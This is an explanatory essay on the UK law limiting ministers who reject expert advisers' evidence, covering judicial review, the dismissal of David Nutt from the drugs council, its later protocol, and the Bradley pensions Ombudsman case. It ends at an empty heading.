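# Legal limits on ministers rejecting the evidence of expert advisory bodies

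## Advice, decisions and judicial review

Governments appoint expert bodies to advise them on matters such as the harm a drug does, the danger a prisoner still poses or the safety of a new technology. Some are statutory advisers, meaning that an Act of Parliament creates them or defines their role. Ministers set up the others without legislation. Both kinds usually advise while someone else decides, and in the United Kingdom a minister may usually reject their advice. Judges have limited that freedom, mostly in disputes about prisons, pensions and planning. The limits also matter for newer bodies such as the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models for the UK government and studies their risks.

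Suppose that an Act lets the environment minister order the owner of a dam to lower the water behind it, and that a flood panel of engineers advises her on such orders. The panel inspects an old earth dam above a town and advises her to order the water lowered. She reads the report but makes no order. A resident of the town wants to know whether that was lawful.

The resident can seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body made a decision lawfully. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, on its page *Judicial review*, describes the procedure as a challenge to how the body reached its decision. It warns that a judge will not substitute his or her own "correct" answer, so the court will not rule on whether the dam is safe.

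The judge reviews the minister's decision rather than the panel's report, because Parliament gave the power to the minister. Lady Carr (2024) made this point in *The Secretary of State for Justice v Robert Sneddon*, which concerned prisoners whom the Parole Board had recommended for open prisons. She held that the justice secretary is the sole decision-maker on such transfers, and that a court should not be distracted by whether the Board's recommendation was reasonable. Two reasonable people can disagree about the same dam, so a resident who challenges the minister's decision will lose if the minister's view is reasonable, however good the panel's report was.

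### Rationality

The resident can challenge the rationality of the refusal, which lawyers also call its reasonableness. The High Court set out the two aspects of rationality in *The Law Society v. The Lord Chancellor* (2018), a dispute over legal aid fees, and Lady Carr adopted them in *Sneddon*.

One aspect concerns the outcome. A decision is unlawful if it falls outside the range open to a reasonable decision-maker. The dam minister would lose on this ground if every engineer who had seen the dam expected it to burst within the month, and nobody had anything to gain from a full reservoir. Such cases are rare, but claimants sometimes win them. *The Judge Over Your Shoulder* (2022), the Government Legal Department's guide to this law for civil servants, gives the example of a 2020 case on Universal Credit, a social security benefit. Some recipients' payments varied sharply from month to month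 because their payday sometimes fell on a weekend or a bank holiday. The Court of Appeal held that no reasonable minister would have refused to fix the problem.

The other aspect concerns the minister's reasoning. She loses if it contains a demonstrable flaw, even if a better-reasoned refusal would have been lawful. The High Court in *Law Society* listed the usual kinds of flaw, and each could arise in the dam example. She might rely heavily on something irrelevant, such as the owner's donations to her party. She might have no evidence for an important step in her reasoning, such as the claim that farms downstream would fail without the water. Her officials might have made a serious error of method by counting the cost of the lost water twice. Or she might believe that the dam passed an inspection last year when the inspectors had in fact gone to a different dam. A factual mistake like this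 counts if the true fact is uncontentious and verifiable and the mistake played a material part in her thinking.

Anyone whose advice a minister has rejected usually has a better chance of challenging the reasoning than the outcome. An expert report sets out the points the minister had to deal with, so a judge can compare it with the minister's reasons and look for gaps. The Government Legal Department also describes a similar case, in which a visa applicant sent in a great deal of new material with a second application and officials refused it simply because they had refused the first. The court called that irrational without having to decide whether he should have had the visa.

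The threshold for judicial intervention is high. Judges intervene less readily where the decision-maker is using professional judgment or technical expertise, or where the choice is largely political, social or economic. They scrutinise a decision more closely where it interferes with a fundamental right. A minister who rejects an expert panel's advice can easily claim the latitude given to political judgment, but her claim to the latitude given to technical expertise is weaker unless her department has its own technical experts.

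### Four things an adviser may supply

The flood panel's report contains different kinds of statements. "Seepage through the core has doubled since 2019" is a finding of fact. "If the reservoir stays full, the chance of a breach this winter is about one in fifty" is an assessment of risk. "Lower the water by four metres before November" is a recommendation. "The safety of a town should come before irrigation" is a view on policy.

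In one of the prison cases that Lady Carr reviewed, Heather Williams QC, sitting as a deputy High Court judge, distinguished findings of fact, which generally concern past events, from assessments of risk, which are predictions. Both are findings in the sense that evidence can support them or count against them. A recommendation follows from findings only when they are combined with a view about what matters and how much.

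A minister can accept every finding in an expert report and still reject its recommendation. Suppose engineers advise lowering a reservoir because seepage through the dam has doubled and the risk of failure is one in fifty. The minister might agree with both findings but keep the water up because the region is in its second year of drought and a million people drink from the reservoir. A court might think her reckless, but she has not contradicted the engineers on anything they know and she does not. If she instead says the risk is one in five thousand, she is disagreeing with people who drilled into the dam, and she needs evidence against their figure, such as a second survey. Judges in the prison cases describe this in terms of the adviser's particular advantage, meaning its better position to judge a point. For some ombudsmen's findings, they have asked ministers to give "cogent reasons"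 for disagreeing, meaning more than a preference for their own view.

Real reports rarely separate facts, predictions and value judgments in this way. "The dam is unsafe" combines a fact about seepage, a prediction about winter and a view about how much risk a town should bear. A minister who answers "I disagree" could be rejecting any of the three, and a challenger has to find out which before anyone can say how strong the minister's reasons needed to be.

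### From no duty to a duty to obey

The minister's duties towards the panel depend first on the Act that gives her the power to decide. The table lists the possible duties from weakest to strongest, with wording that Parliament might have used for the dam.

| Duty | Wording in the imaginary Act | What the minister has to do |
|---|---|---|
| None | "The minister may order the owner to lower the water." | Decide rationally. She need not ask the panel. |
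| To consult | "... after consulting the flood panel." | Ask the panel before deciding, and consider its answer. |
| To have regard | "The minister must have regard to the panel's advice." | Take the advice into account, without having to follow it. |
| To respond | "The minister must reply to the panel within three months." | Give the panel an answer. |
| To explain departure | "If the minister does not follow the advice, she must publish her reasons." | State publicly why she chose otherwise. |
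| To follow | "The minister must make the order if the panel so directs." | Make the order. |

The order is approximate, because a proper consultation already includes considering the answer and Parliament can put several of these duties into one Act. In an Act, "may" normally leaves the minister a choice and "shall" normally does not, although the Government Legal Department notes that judges have sometimes read "may" as imposing a duty where everything else in the Act supported that reading.

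Even a minister with no duty towards the panel cannot ignore whatever she likes. In a 2020 case about Heathrow Airport, summarised by the Government Legal Department, the Supreme Court sorted the considerations that bear on a decision into three groups: those that an Act expressly or by implication requires the decision-maker to consider, those that it forbids her to consider, and the many others that she may consider if she thinks fit. A matter in the third group becomes compulsory only if it is so obviously material that no reasonable person would leave it out. A report to the minister that the dam is leaking would very probably qualify. She must also take reasonable steps to gather the information she needs to make the decision, an old rule that the Supreme Court repeated in *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017). That could mean asking the panel even where the Act does not mention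 doing so.

In *Law Society* the High Court repeated the accepted tests for a lawful consultation. It must take place while proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for an intelligent reply, allow enough time for one, and end with conscientious consideration of the replies. The Lord Chancellor failed the test about reasons. He had cut the maximum number of pages of prosecution evidence that counted towards defence solicitors' fees from 10,000 to 6,000, to reverse a rise in costs that his officials put at £33 million a year. The consultation papers contained neither that figure nor the analysis behind it, which had two serious flaws that solicitors could have pointed out. The court held that the process was so unfair as to be unlawful. Judges developed these tests largely for people whom a decision affects, and they apply them flexibly, but the same principles extend to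 experts. For example, a minister does not consult the flood panel by sending it a signed decision and inviting comments.

A duty to have regard to something is often weaker than it sounds. Planning law, for example, requires a local authority to have regard to the development plan for its area when it deals with an application. But once a decision-maker has considered what the law requires, she may decide how much weight to give it, including none, so long as her choice is rational. She also need not read all the evidence herself. The Government Legal Department describes a challenge to a ban on a herbal substance, in which the minister had not seen a leading expert's full case against the ban. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision because officials had given the minister a fair summary of the objections. Decision-makers must also think about advice before accepting it. An official who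 decides on a minister's behalf and merely rubber-stamps an outside body's recommendation has not exercised the power that Parliament gave.

The word "advice" no longer fits at the bottom of the table. The justice secretary may decide on transfers to open prisons without consulting the Parole Board. But as Lady Carr pointed out, a different Act requires him to refer certain life prisoners to the Board and to release them if it directs him to. The Board is then judging much the same danger as when it advises on transfers, but it makes the decision instead of the minister.

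### When a minister must give reasons

If the dams Act does not require the minister to explain her decision, she can often withhold her reasons. English common law (law made by judges case by case, rather than by Parliament) imposes no general duty on public authorities to give reasons, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Dover*. It does impose a duty where fairness requires one, and in several of the leading examples the decision-maker had departed from advice.

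In *Doody*, the Home Secretary set the minimum time that a murderer would serve before the Parole Board could consider release, after receiving the trial judge's recommendation. The House of Lords held that he had to tell the prisoner what the judge had recommended and give his own reasons, including why he had taken a different view. Otherwise the prisoner had virtually no means of knowing whether the Home Secretary had made an error that a court could correct.

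*Dover* itself concerned a planning committee. A developer wanted to build more than 500 homes as part of a large scheme near the town, partly in a protected landscape. The council's officers supported the scheme only with changes, including a limit of 365 homes on the protected site, and advised that the smaller version could be financially sounder. The committee rejected the limit on the ground that it might jeopardise the scheme. It also thought that screening would minimise the harm to the landscape, although its officers had said that landscaping would be "largely ineffective". The committee did not explain why it disagreed with its officers on either point, and the Supreme Court quashed the permission.

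The Supreme Court did not need the common law to find that the council had to give reasons, because environmental regulations already required it to state its main ones. But the court also said when judges should impose the duty without such a rule. The typical case is a planning permission that councillors grant despite substantial public opposition and against their officers' advice, for a project that departs in a major way from established policy. Readers can find a committee's reasons in its officers' report when it follows their advice, but not when it overrules them.

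The residents below the dam could make much the same argument, since the panel's report explains only why the water level should be lowered. It would be a good argument, but it might not succeed, because the judge would have to extend a rule from prison and planning cases to dam safety, and the UK Supreme Court said the common law should fill such gaps only where the case for doing so is particularly strong.

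Where a minister has a duty to give reasons, a short letter may satisfy it. The reasons must be intelligible and adequate, and must address the main points in dispute, though not every point raised. The Supreme Court, quoting an earlier judge, has said they must leave no room for "genuine as opposed to forensic doubt" about what the authority decided and why. Even a minister who may keep her reasons private must have rational grounds for her decision, because that is a separate requirement.

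### Winning, and what happens next

If the resident wins, the judge will normally quash the refusal, which means that in law it never had any effect, and send the matter back to the minister to decide again. The judge will not order the water to be lowered on the basis of the panel's report. Section 31 of the *Senior Courts Act 1981* lets the High Court substitute its own decision for a quashed one only if a court or tribunal, rather than a minister, made the original decision and could have reached only one decision without the legal error.

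The minister may not even have to decide again, because remedies are at the judge's discretion. *The Administrative Court Judicial Review Guide 2025* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025) lists grounds for withholding them, such as an error that made no difference to the decision. But the court must refuse relief if the claimant would very probably have ended up in much the same position had the public body acted lawfully, unless there is an exceptional public interest in granting it. A minister who forgot to consult the flood panel could argue that she would have kept the reservoir full whatever it told her. Jackson, in *The “highly likely” test under s.31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act*, reports a 2025 case, *Hippolyte*, in which the Court of Appeal stressed the limits of this argument and overturned a lower court's refusal of relief.

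When a court sends a decision back, the minister may lawfully reach the same result with better reasons. In July 2020 the transport secretary approved the reopening of Manston Airport in Kent against the recommendation of the inspectors who had examined the project. *Manston Airport DCO Quashed*, by 39 Essex Chambers, reports that he then conceded that his reasons were inadequate. The High Court quashed the approval in February 2021. After reconsidering the project, his department approved it again in August 2022, giving what the aviation news service FlightGlobal called a detailed series of reasons. Opponents also challenged the second approval, but lost in the High Court and then, in May 2024, in the Court of Appeal, as the barristers' chambers Francis Taylor Building recorded in *Court of Appeal Refuses an Appeal Against High Court’s Decision to Dismiss* (2024).

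Courts have ruled both for and against prisoners challenging the justice secretary's refusal to move them to open prisons. Karl Oakley, serving a life sentence for manslaughter, persuaded a judge to quash the refusal in his case because the reasons were inadequate. In April 2023 the minister refused again, relying on new evidence from prison psychologists, and Lady Carr upheld that decision. Robert Sneddon also won in the High Court, and the minister reconsidered and accepted the Parole Board's recommendation in February 2024. Eight months later the Court of Appeal held that the original refusal had been lawful.

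## The dismissal of David Nutt

The best-known British dispute over rejected expert advice seems never to have led to a court judgment. On 30 October 2009 the Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed Professor David Nutt, a specialist in how drugs act on the brain, as chair of the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD), a statutory adviser. Johnson's predecessor had rejected the Council's advice on cannabis and ecstasy, and Nutt had publicly criticised her for it. Different law governs whether a Home Secretary may reject the Council's advice and whether he may dismiss its chair, but accounts of the affair often conflate the two questions.

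### Cannabis, ecstasy and horse riding

British law sorts illegal drugs into three classes, with maximum prison sentences for possession of seven years for Class A, five for Class B and two for Class C. In 2004 the government moved cannabis from Class B to Class C. The Council reviewed the evidence in 2008 and advised leaving it there. Jacqui Smith, then Home Secretary, announced in May 2008 that she would move it back to Class B anyway, and the change took effect in January 2009. She called this a precautionary step, citing uncertainty about how stronger strains affected users' mental health.

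Nutt, who became chair after the cannabis report, thought the precaution was out of proportion to the risk. According to *Sacked* (Laurance, 2009), he argued that to prevent one episode of schizophrenia linked to cannabis, the government would have to stop 5,000 men aged 20 to 25 from ever using the drug.

In January 2009 Nutt published a paper in the *Journal of Psychopharmacology* about "equasy", his name for an imaginary addiction to horse riding. Riding killed about 100 people a year and ecstasy about 30. He put the chance of serious harm at roughly one in 350 rides and one in 10,000 ecstasy tablets. He wanted readers to ask why they judged the dangers of illegal drugs by a different standard from those of other pastimes. Smith reprimanded him, and in February he apologised. The same month the Council advised moving ecstasy from Class A to Class B, and Smith refused.

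According to the Media Awareness Project's *Chief Scientist Speaks Out to Support Sacked Adviser's*, a copy of a newspaper report, the government's chief scientific adviser, Professor John Beddington, wrote to Smith in January 2009 because she seemed to have pre-empted the advice on ecstasy. In March he told her that her public criticism of Nutt might discourage scientists from working with the government.

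Johnson replaced Smith in June. In July Nutt gave a lecture at King's College London at the invitation of the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, a research charity, which published an edited version on 29 October. The Institute of Alcohol Studies' *Prof David Nutt sacked from Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs* summarises part of it. Nutt cited a 2007 *Lancet* paper in which he and colleagues had ranked alcohol as more harmful than every Class C drug and most Class B drugs. He also said it was artificial to separate alcohol and tobacco from illegal drugs, described the risk of psychosis from cannabis as "relatively small", and accused Smith of distorting and devaluing research.

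Johnson wrote to Nutt the next day. He said that he could not have the public confusing scientific advice with policy and had therefore lost confidence in Nutt as an adviser. *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary* (Corbyn, 2009) quotes his request that Nutt step down "with immediate effect". Les King, a chemist, and Marion Walker, who represented the Royal Pharmaceutical Society, soon resigned from the Council in protest. The remaining 28 members met Johnson on 10 November, and Simon Campbell, John Marsden and Ian Ragan then left too.

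### What the Misuse of Drugs Act requires

Section 1 of the *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971* created the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. The Council must keep drug misuse in the United Kingdom under review and advise ministers on what to do about it, either when they ask or when it thinks fit. Its advice can cover treatment, research and public education as well as changes to the law.

The Home Secretary's duty is much narrower. To control a new drug or move one between classes, the government needs an Order in Council, a form of secondary legislation that the monarch makes on ministers' recommendation. Both Houses of Parliament must first approve a draft. Under section 2(5) of the *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971*, the Home Secretary may not lay that draft before Parliament "except after consultation with or on the recommendation of the Advisory Council". Section 2 requires the Home Secretary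 to consult the Council, but not to follow its advice or explain a departure from it.

The duty to consult also applies only when a minister seeks to change a drug's classification. Smith had to consult the Council before moving cannabis because the move required an order. Leaving ecstasy in Class A required no order, so section 2(5) did not apply to that decision, however early she made it. Her rejection of the Council's advice on ecstasy, which Beddington complained about, was therefore harder to challenge under the Act than her rejection of its advice on cannabis.

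The substance of the cannabis decision would also have been difficult to challenge because the Act contains no test of how harmful a drug must be to belong in Class A, B or C. It defines a Class B drug as one that appears in Part II of a list, and the Home Secretary proposes what goes on the list. Smith could accept the Council's finding that cannabis posed a modest risk and still put it in Class B because she preferred caution, and a court would have found it hard to call that irrational. Her decision would have been easier to challenge if she had relied on a false statement about the evidence. For example, Nutt complained that the prime minister, Gordon Brown, called cannabis "lethal", which it is not. If Smith had based her order on that claim, a judge could have found a demonstrable flaw in her reasoning.

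The common law probably would not have supplied the missing duty to give reasons either. The examples in *Doody* and *Dover* concerned one prisoner's sentence and one planning permission, whereas a drug order applies to everyone, and the minister has to defend it in Parliament before it takes effect.

### Consulting with a closed mind

A Home Secretary might tell a newspaper on Monday that she will move a drug to Class B, receive the Council's report on Friday, and lay her draft order a month later. She would have heard from the Council before laying the order, but whether that counts as consultation depends on the term's legal meaning.

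Two of the four consultation tests from *Law Society* matter here. Consultation must take place while proposals are still at a formative stage, and the decision-maker must conscientiously consider the responses. All four tests began as a barrister's submission in a 1985 case about school closures, and the UK Supreme Court endorsed them in *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014).

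Haringey, a London council, faced a cut in the central government money that paid for council tax relief for poorer residents. It had to consult on a replacement scheme, and sent a document to about 36,000 households. In it, the council explained that relief would fall by about a fifth for people of working age, and asked how to share out the loss. It did not mention that it could instead cover the gap by raising council tax, cutting services or drawing on £76.8 million of reserves. Lord Wilson held the consultation unlawful because the council had presented the main choice as "an accomplished fact" and invited views only on the details.

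He gave several purposes for consultation, one of which was that it tends to produce better decisions because the decision-maker gets all the relevant information and someone tests it. Parliament required Home Secretaries to consult the ACMD for this purpose, and the advice cannot improve the decision if the minister has settled the matter before the report arrives. On this reasoning, the Home Secretary in the Monday example has probably not consulted at all, provided she meant what she told the newspaper.

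A minister may have a preferred option and say so, and Lord Wilson accepted that a public body can consult on its preferred scheme. Lord Reed, in the same case, warned against applying the tests mechanically, because statutory duties to consult vary and some arise only after a body has decided on a proposal. Section 2(5) could be read that way, since it forbids the Home Secretary to lay a draft order without consulting, and the order has usually been drafted by then. A minister can therefore safely say "I am minded to move this drug to Class B, subject to the Council's advice", but not "I will move it whatever the Council says". Ministers usually say something in between, and a judge would then look for evidence that the advice received real attention, such as a submission from officials that addressed each of the Council's points.

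Colin Blakemore, a former head of the Medical Research Council, complained in 2009 that ministers had rejected advice before it was published. If that happened with cannabis, there was at least an arguable legal case against the order. A challenge over ecstasy would have been harder, because ministers did not have to consult. But the courts hold that a body which chooses to consult must do it properly, so a minister who requests a report the law doesn't require, then decides before receiving it, may still be open to challenge.

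Winning a legal challenge might not have achieved much. The Supreme Court declared Haringey's consultation unlawful but declined to order another, because the scheme had by then run for nearly two years. Since 2015 a Home Secretary could also argue that the result would very probably have been the same after a proper consultation. That argument would be odd if the court had just found that the minister had a closed mind, because the minister would be relying on that fault as the best evidence.

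### The power to dismiss

Johnson wrote to *The Guardian* that he had removed Nutt because "he cannot be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy", as Corbyn (2009) reported in *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal*. He did not claim that Nutt's science was wrong. In the Commons he described the chair's role as "to advise rather than criticise", according to The Independent's *I lost confidence in drugs adviser, says Johnson*, and objected that Nutt had reopened February's argument in the national press without telling the department.

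The case for dismissing Nutt has some merit, because when the chair of the government's drugs council attacks the government's drugs policy, listeners may not know whether they are hearing the Council's evidence or his own political views. *Was Alan Johnson Right to Call for Professor Nutt's Resignation?* (2009), published by the London think tank Civitas, defended the dismissal on the basis of what Nutt had accepted when he became chair, and argued that it did not suppress free speech. The Conservative opposition thought Johnson should have acted sooner.

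Nutt replied that science and policy overlap, and that a government loses a major source of careful advice if it excludes scientists from that overlap. He said his job was to help the government and Parliament with the health of the population, and that a council had little independence if a Home Secretary could sack its members on a whim. He had also discussed the lecture with the Home Office in advance, but that does not quite answer Johnson's complaint, which was about the publication in October.

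Johnson's argument works better against some statements in the published lecture than others. The claim that alcohol and tobacco belong in the same framework as illegal drugs is a view on policy, and the claim that Smith had distorted research is an accusation against a minister. But the estimate of the risk of psychosis from cannabis is the kind of assessment that Parliament set up the Council to make. MPs and peers also vote on every drug order. If the chair may not repeat the Council's findings once the Home Secretary has rejected them, Parliament loses its best-informed witness when it has to decide.

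Johnson very probably had the legal power to dismiss Nutt. Schedule 1 to the *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971* lets the Home Secretary appoint the Council's members and choose one of them as chair, but it contains no rule about removing them. Courts generally read a power to appoint as including a power to dismiss, so a challenge would have had to attack the way Johnson used the power. Employment law was unlikely to help Nutt because he was an unpaid adviser rather than an employee.

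Nutt's most promising argument was probably about procedure. In *Ridge v Baldwin* (1964) the House of Lords held that Brighton's police committee had unlawfully dismissed its chief constable, because it had not told him the case against him or let him answer it. But the Lords treated people who hold office "at pleasure", meaning for as long as the appointing authority wants them, as having no such right. Judges have since become more willing to require a hearing. In *Shoesmith* (2011) the Court of Appeal held that the children's secretary, Ed Balls, had acted unlawfully in December 2008 when he removed Haringey's director of children's services without giving her a proper chance to respond. A court might have required less for Nutt, because his post was unpaid and she had lost a salaried career. Still, a letter asking him to go at once, sent the day after the publication, gave him little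 chance to respond.

Nutt could also have relied on freedom of expression, which article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects and the Human Rights Act 1998 makes enforceable in British courts. Johnson would have had to show that dismissal was a proportionate way of preventing public confusion. A judge might well have asked why a statement that Nutt spoke only for himself would not have been enough. In Johnson's favour, Nutt kept his university post and could go on expressing the same views.

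A further argument was that Johnson had used his power for the wrong purpose. Since *Padfield* (1968), in which the House of Lords ruled against an agriculture minister over a complaint by milk producers, ministers have had to use statutory powers to promote the aims of the Act that confers them. Removing a chair because his advice was unwelcome would defeat the aim of having an expert council. But Nutt would have had to prove that this was the reason, which Johnson had publicly denied.

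Nutt might finally have argued that Johnson had his facts wrong. Richard Garside, director of the centre that hosted the lecture, insisted in *Open letter to the Home Secretary* that Nutt had spoken as a professor at Imperial College London and that the publicity had said so. But Johnson had written in his letter that a chair "cannot avoid appearing to implicate the Council". That is a judgement about how the public would take the lecture, so a disclaimer does not prove it false.

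No reported judgment appears to address any of these points, and Nutt does not seem to have brought a claim. In January 2010 he launched an independent committee of drug scientists instead. Even if he had won on procedure, he would probably have gained only a chance to make his case before Johnson dismissed him again.

### The rules that followed

Johnson made concessions at the meeting of 10 November. In *Scientific Advice and Government*, the Labour MP Lynne Jones (2009) recorded that he had committed to write to the whole ACMD with his reasons if he rejected its advice in future. A news report copied on the blog alanindyfed (2009) adds that he would meet the chair before finally deciding to reject advice. Nutt compared the changes to rearranging deckchairs on the Titanic, but the ACMD's annual report for 2009–10 called the joint statement with Johnson a very positive step forward, while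 admitting that the dismissal had been destabilising.

Scientists wanted rules for the whole of government. An existing *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees* gave general guidance on how such bodies should work and incorporated the standards of conduct expected of anyone in public office. Johnson had in effect invoked those standards against Nutt when he wrote that the lecture breached the "general standards of public life" that went with his position. The Campaign for Science & Engineering's *Principles on the treatment of independent scientific advice provided to government* (2009) called for a code of conduct that would also bind ministers, and for a review of how the existing code treated dismissal.

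Ministers published draft principles for relations between government and its scientific advisers, then a final version on 24 March 2010. *Don't undermine mutual trust, scientific advisers told* (Corbyn, 2010) reports that ministers dropped a phrase about the two sides working together "to reach a shared position". Despite protests from senior academics, they kept a phrase saying that neither side should act to undermine mutual trust.

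The UK government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010) allow advisers to speak publicly about their advice even when it seems inconsistent with policy, so long as they make clear in what capacity they speak. Ministers should not prejudge advice, or criticise or reject it before publication. They should explain their decisions publicly, particularly when they depart from scientific advice, and should normally meet the committee's chair before rejecting it. If these rules had existed in 2009, Smith's handling of the ecstasy report would have looked like a breach of them. They would have helped Nutt less, because they contain no grounds or procedure for dismissal, and a minister could still say that a hostile lecture had undermined mutual trust.

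The Home Office's *Working protocol between the Home Secretary and the Advisory Council*, which both sides agreed on 14 November 2011, sets out more detailed rules for drugs. Theresa May, then Home Secretary, announced it to Parliament the next day in *Working protocol agreed between the Home Secretary and the Advisory Council* (2011). The protocol commits ministers not to prejudge advice, to talk to the chair before finally rejecting any, and to write to the Council with reasons for rejecting a key recommendation before the Home Office comments publicly. Ministers will also "look to" publish a response within three months. In return, the chair must raise any substantive matter of drugs policy with ministers before speaking about it in public, which is roughly what Johnson had complained that Nutt failed to do.

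In the same week, a change to the Council's membership took effect. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 originally required the Council to include at least one person with wide and recent experience of each of medicine, dentistry, veterinary medicine, pharmacy, the pharmaceutical industry and other chemistry. Resignations could therefore leave it without an expert the law required, and the first two members to resign in 2009 were a chemist and a pharmacist. The Police Reform and Social Responsibility Act 2011 deleted the requirement. The protocol now contains a longer list of fields, to which the Home Secretary gives "due regard" when making appointments. A Council with no chemist would no longer breach an Act of Parliament, although it would be hard to reconcile with the protocol, which is only an agreement.

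The 2011 Act also created temporary orders, which control a new drug for up to a year. The Home Secretary must consult the Council about these as well, but need only consult the chair or one delegated member if a drug seems to pose an urgent and significant threat. The Home Secretary appoints the chair, and so also chooses who gives the advice in these urgent cases.

None of these documents gives anyone a direct right to sue. A department or adviser with a complaint under the Principles takes it to the department's chief scientific adviser. Serious cases go up to the government's chief scientific adviser and, where ministers complain, the science minister. Since 2010, the Ministerial Code, which the prime minister enforces, has directed ministers to have regard to the Principles.

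A court might nevertheless enforce parts of the protocol indirectly. In *Moseley* Lord Reed noted that a promise or settled practice of consultation can create a legitimate expectation, which public bodies must normally honour. The UK Supreme Court also held in *Mandalia* (2015) that officials had to follow their published guidance on incomplete visa applications unless they had a good reason not to. The promises to speak to the chair and to send written reasons are specific enough to fit this approach, and each uses the word "will". The three-month target probably does not fit, because the protocol lets ministers extend it. The equivalent passages of the Principles would be harder to enforce because they say only what ministers "should" or "should normally" do. Nobody seems to have tested these arguments in court, and the Council is an unlikely claimant because the Home Secretary appoints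 its members.

The protocol also does not protect advisers from dismissal. A minister must talk to the chair before rejecting advice but can still replace the chair, much as the US health secretary replaced his whole vaccine committee in 2025.

### Khat, nitrous oxide and ketamine

Home Secretaries have continued to reject the Council's advice. In January 2013 it advised against controlling khat, a leaf chewed as a mild stimulant, mainly in Somali, Yemeni and Ethiopian communities, because it found too little evidence of harm. On 3 July Theresa May announced that she would put khat in Class C. She argued partly that other European countries had banned it and Britain risked becoming a hub for smuggling it to them. The Council's evidence on health did not contradict this argument. The Home Office's *Letter to ACMD on their advice on khat* later responded more fully to the Council's other recommendations.

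The government also overruled the Council on nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, in 2023. The Council reported in March that controlling it under the 1971 Act would be disproportionate to its harms and would burden its many legitimate users, from dentists to caterers. Later that month the government announced a ban on possessing it for its effects, as part of a plan against antisocial behaviour, and it became a Class C drug on 8 November. An ACMD corporate report covering 2023 records that the Council dealt with ministers in accordance with the protocol. A Home Secretary can evidently follow the protocol in full and still overrule the Council within weeks.

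The more recent problem has been delay. On 18 February 2026 the policing minister, Sarah Jones (2026), responded to three of the Council's reports on medicines in *Government response to 3 ACMD reports*. The Council had published the reports in August 2025, and the response came about three months after the protocol's target.

By then ministers also had the ACMD's advice on ketamine, an anaesthetic that damages the bladder with heavy use. The government had asked for a review of the drug's harms in January 2025. On 28 January 2026 the ACMD (2026) advised keeping it in Class B. It found that ketamine's acute harms, including deaths, matched that class, and that a move to Class A was unlikely by itself to reduce use. Police Professional's *APCC 'disappointed' at failure to reclassify ketamine as Class A drug* reported the response of the association of police and crime commissioners. On 18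 May, after the three months had passed, Jones (2026) told Parliament in *Ketamine* only that ministers would consider the fifteen recommendations carefully and respond as soon as possible.

If ministers accept the advice on classification, they need no order. If they choose Class A, section 2(5) is unlikely to stop them because they have already consulted the Council, and the argument would be about their reasons. They could say that a higher class expresses society's disapproval, or that dealers deserve longer sentences whatever happens to demand. Saying that Class A will cut use would be riskier, because the Council predicted otherwise and pointed out in its full report, *Ketamine*, that illicit use had kept rising since the government last moved the drug up a class, in 2014.

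## The Bradley case: rejecting the Ombudsman's findings

No court seems to have ruled on how good a Home Secretary's reasons for rejecting the drugs council's advice must be. In 2006 four people who had lost company pensions raised the same question about the work and pensions secretary, who had rejected a report by the Parliamentary Ombudsman. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government departments, had found that official leaflets misled people about the safety of their pensions. The High Court ruled against the minister in 2007, and so did the Court of Appeal in February 2008, for different reasons. The requirement of cogent reasons comes from the Court of Appeal's judgment, *Bradley*.

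### An investigator of complaints

The Parliamentary Commissioner Act 1967 created the Ombudsman. A member of the public who has suffered injustice through a department's "maladministration" can complain to an MP, who can pass the complaint to the Ombudsman. The Act does not define maladministration, but lawyers still use a list given by Richard Crossman, the minister who presented the bill to the Commons. It includes bias, neglect, delay, incompetence and arbitrariness. A decision does not count as maladministration merely because it is unwise.

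The Ombudsman investigates in private and must let the department answer the allegations. She can compel witnesses and documents much as a High Court judge can. Her report states whether there was maladministration and whether it caused injustice, and it usually recommends a remedy, which she cannot enforce. Ann Abraham, the Ombudsman in the pensions affair, thought the lack of enforcement power had not limited the office much. In her foreword to a survey of its work by the legal scholar Richard Kirkham, she recalled its first major investigation, in 1967–68, which led the Foreign Office to reconsider compensation over the Sachsenhausen concentration camp. Departments usually gave way in the end, so judges had no occasion to decide what the law required of a department that refused.

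Unlike a scientific adviser such as the drugs council, the Ombudsman establishes what a department has already done to somebody. Her advantage is that she has read the files, has questioned both sides and has no stake in the outcome. She does not need to know more about pensions than the pensions department does.

The minister who receives the Ombudsman's report runs the department it criticises. A Home Secretary who disagrees with the drugs council about ecstasy, by contrast, is not defending herself against a complaint. If a department could dismiss a finding against itself whenever it disagreed, the complainant would again have only the department's word that it had behaved properly.

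### The leaflet and the lost pensions

After the publisher Robert Maxwell died in 1991, investigators discovered that he had taken hundreds of millions of pounds from his companies' pension funds. Parliament responded with the Pensions Act 1995. From 1997 the Act set a minimum level of funding for schemes that promised a pension based on salary.

The minimum was lower than many members supposed. When an employer collapsed and the trustees wound up its scheme, they secured the pensions of retired members first, and younger members shared what was left. Buying younger members a guaranteed income on the open market cost far more than the official formula assumed, so a scheme could meet the minimum in full and still leave a worker in his fifties with a fraction of his promised pension.

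A 1996 government leaflet, PEC 3, summarised the new law. It said the government "wanted to remove any worries people had" about the safety of company pensions after Maxwell, and described a new rule aimed at making sure schemes had enough money to meet their members' pension rights. It did not warn that members could lose most of their pensions if their scheme closed. Many schemes did close. The pensions expert Ros Altmann, in *Victory again in Judicial Review Appeal*, estimated that 125,000 or more people lost out between 1997 and 2005, while The Independent's *DWP may go to House of Lords after losing pensions appeal* put the number at 140,000.

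Abraham published her report, *Trusting in the Pensions Promise*, on 15 March 2006. It contained three findings of maladministration:

1. Official information about the security of pensions was "sometimes inaccurate, often incomplete, largely inconsistent and therefore potentially misleading".
2. The department had responded badly when the actuarial profession recommended that schemes warn their members of the risks of a winding-up.
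3. The department had approved a weakening of the funding minimum in 2002 without proper care.

The Ombudsman also found that maladministration was one of the causes of injustice. She recommended that the government consider restoring the lost pensions in full, apologising, and making payments for distress. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the government rejected all but one of her findings and recommendations, in a written statement on the day of publication and a longer Commons speech the next day.

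### Three tests for the court

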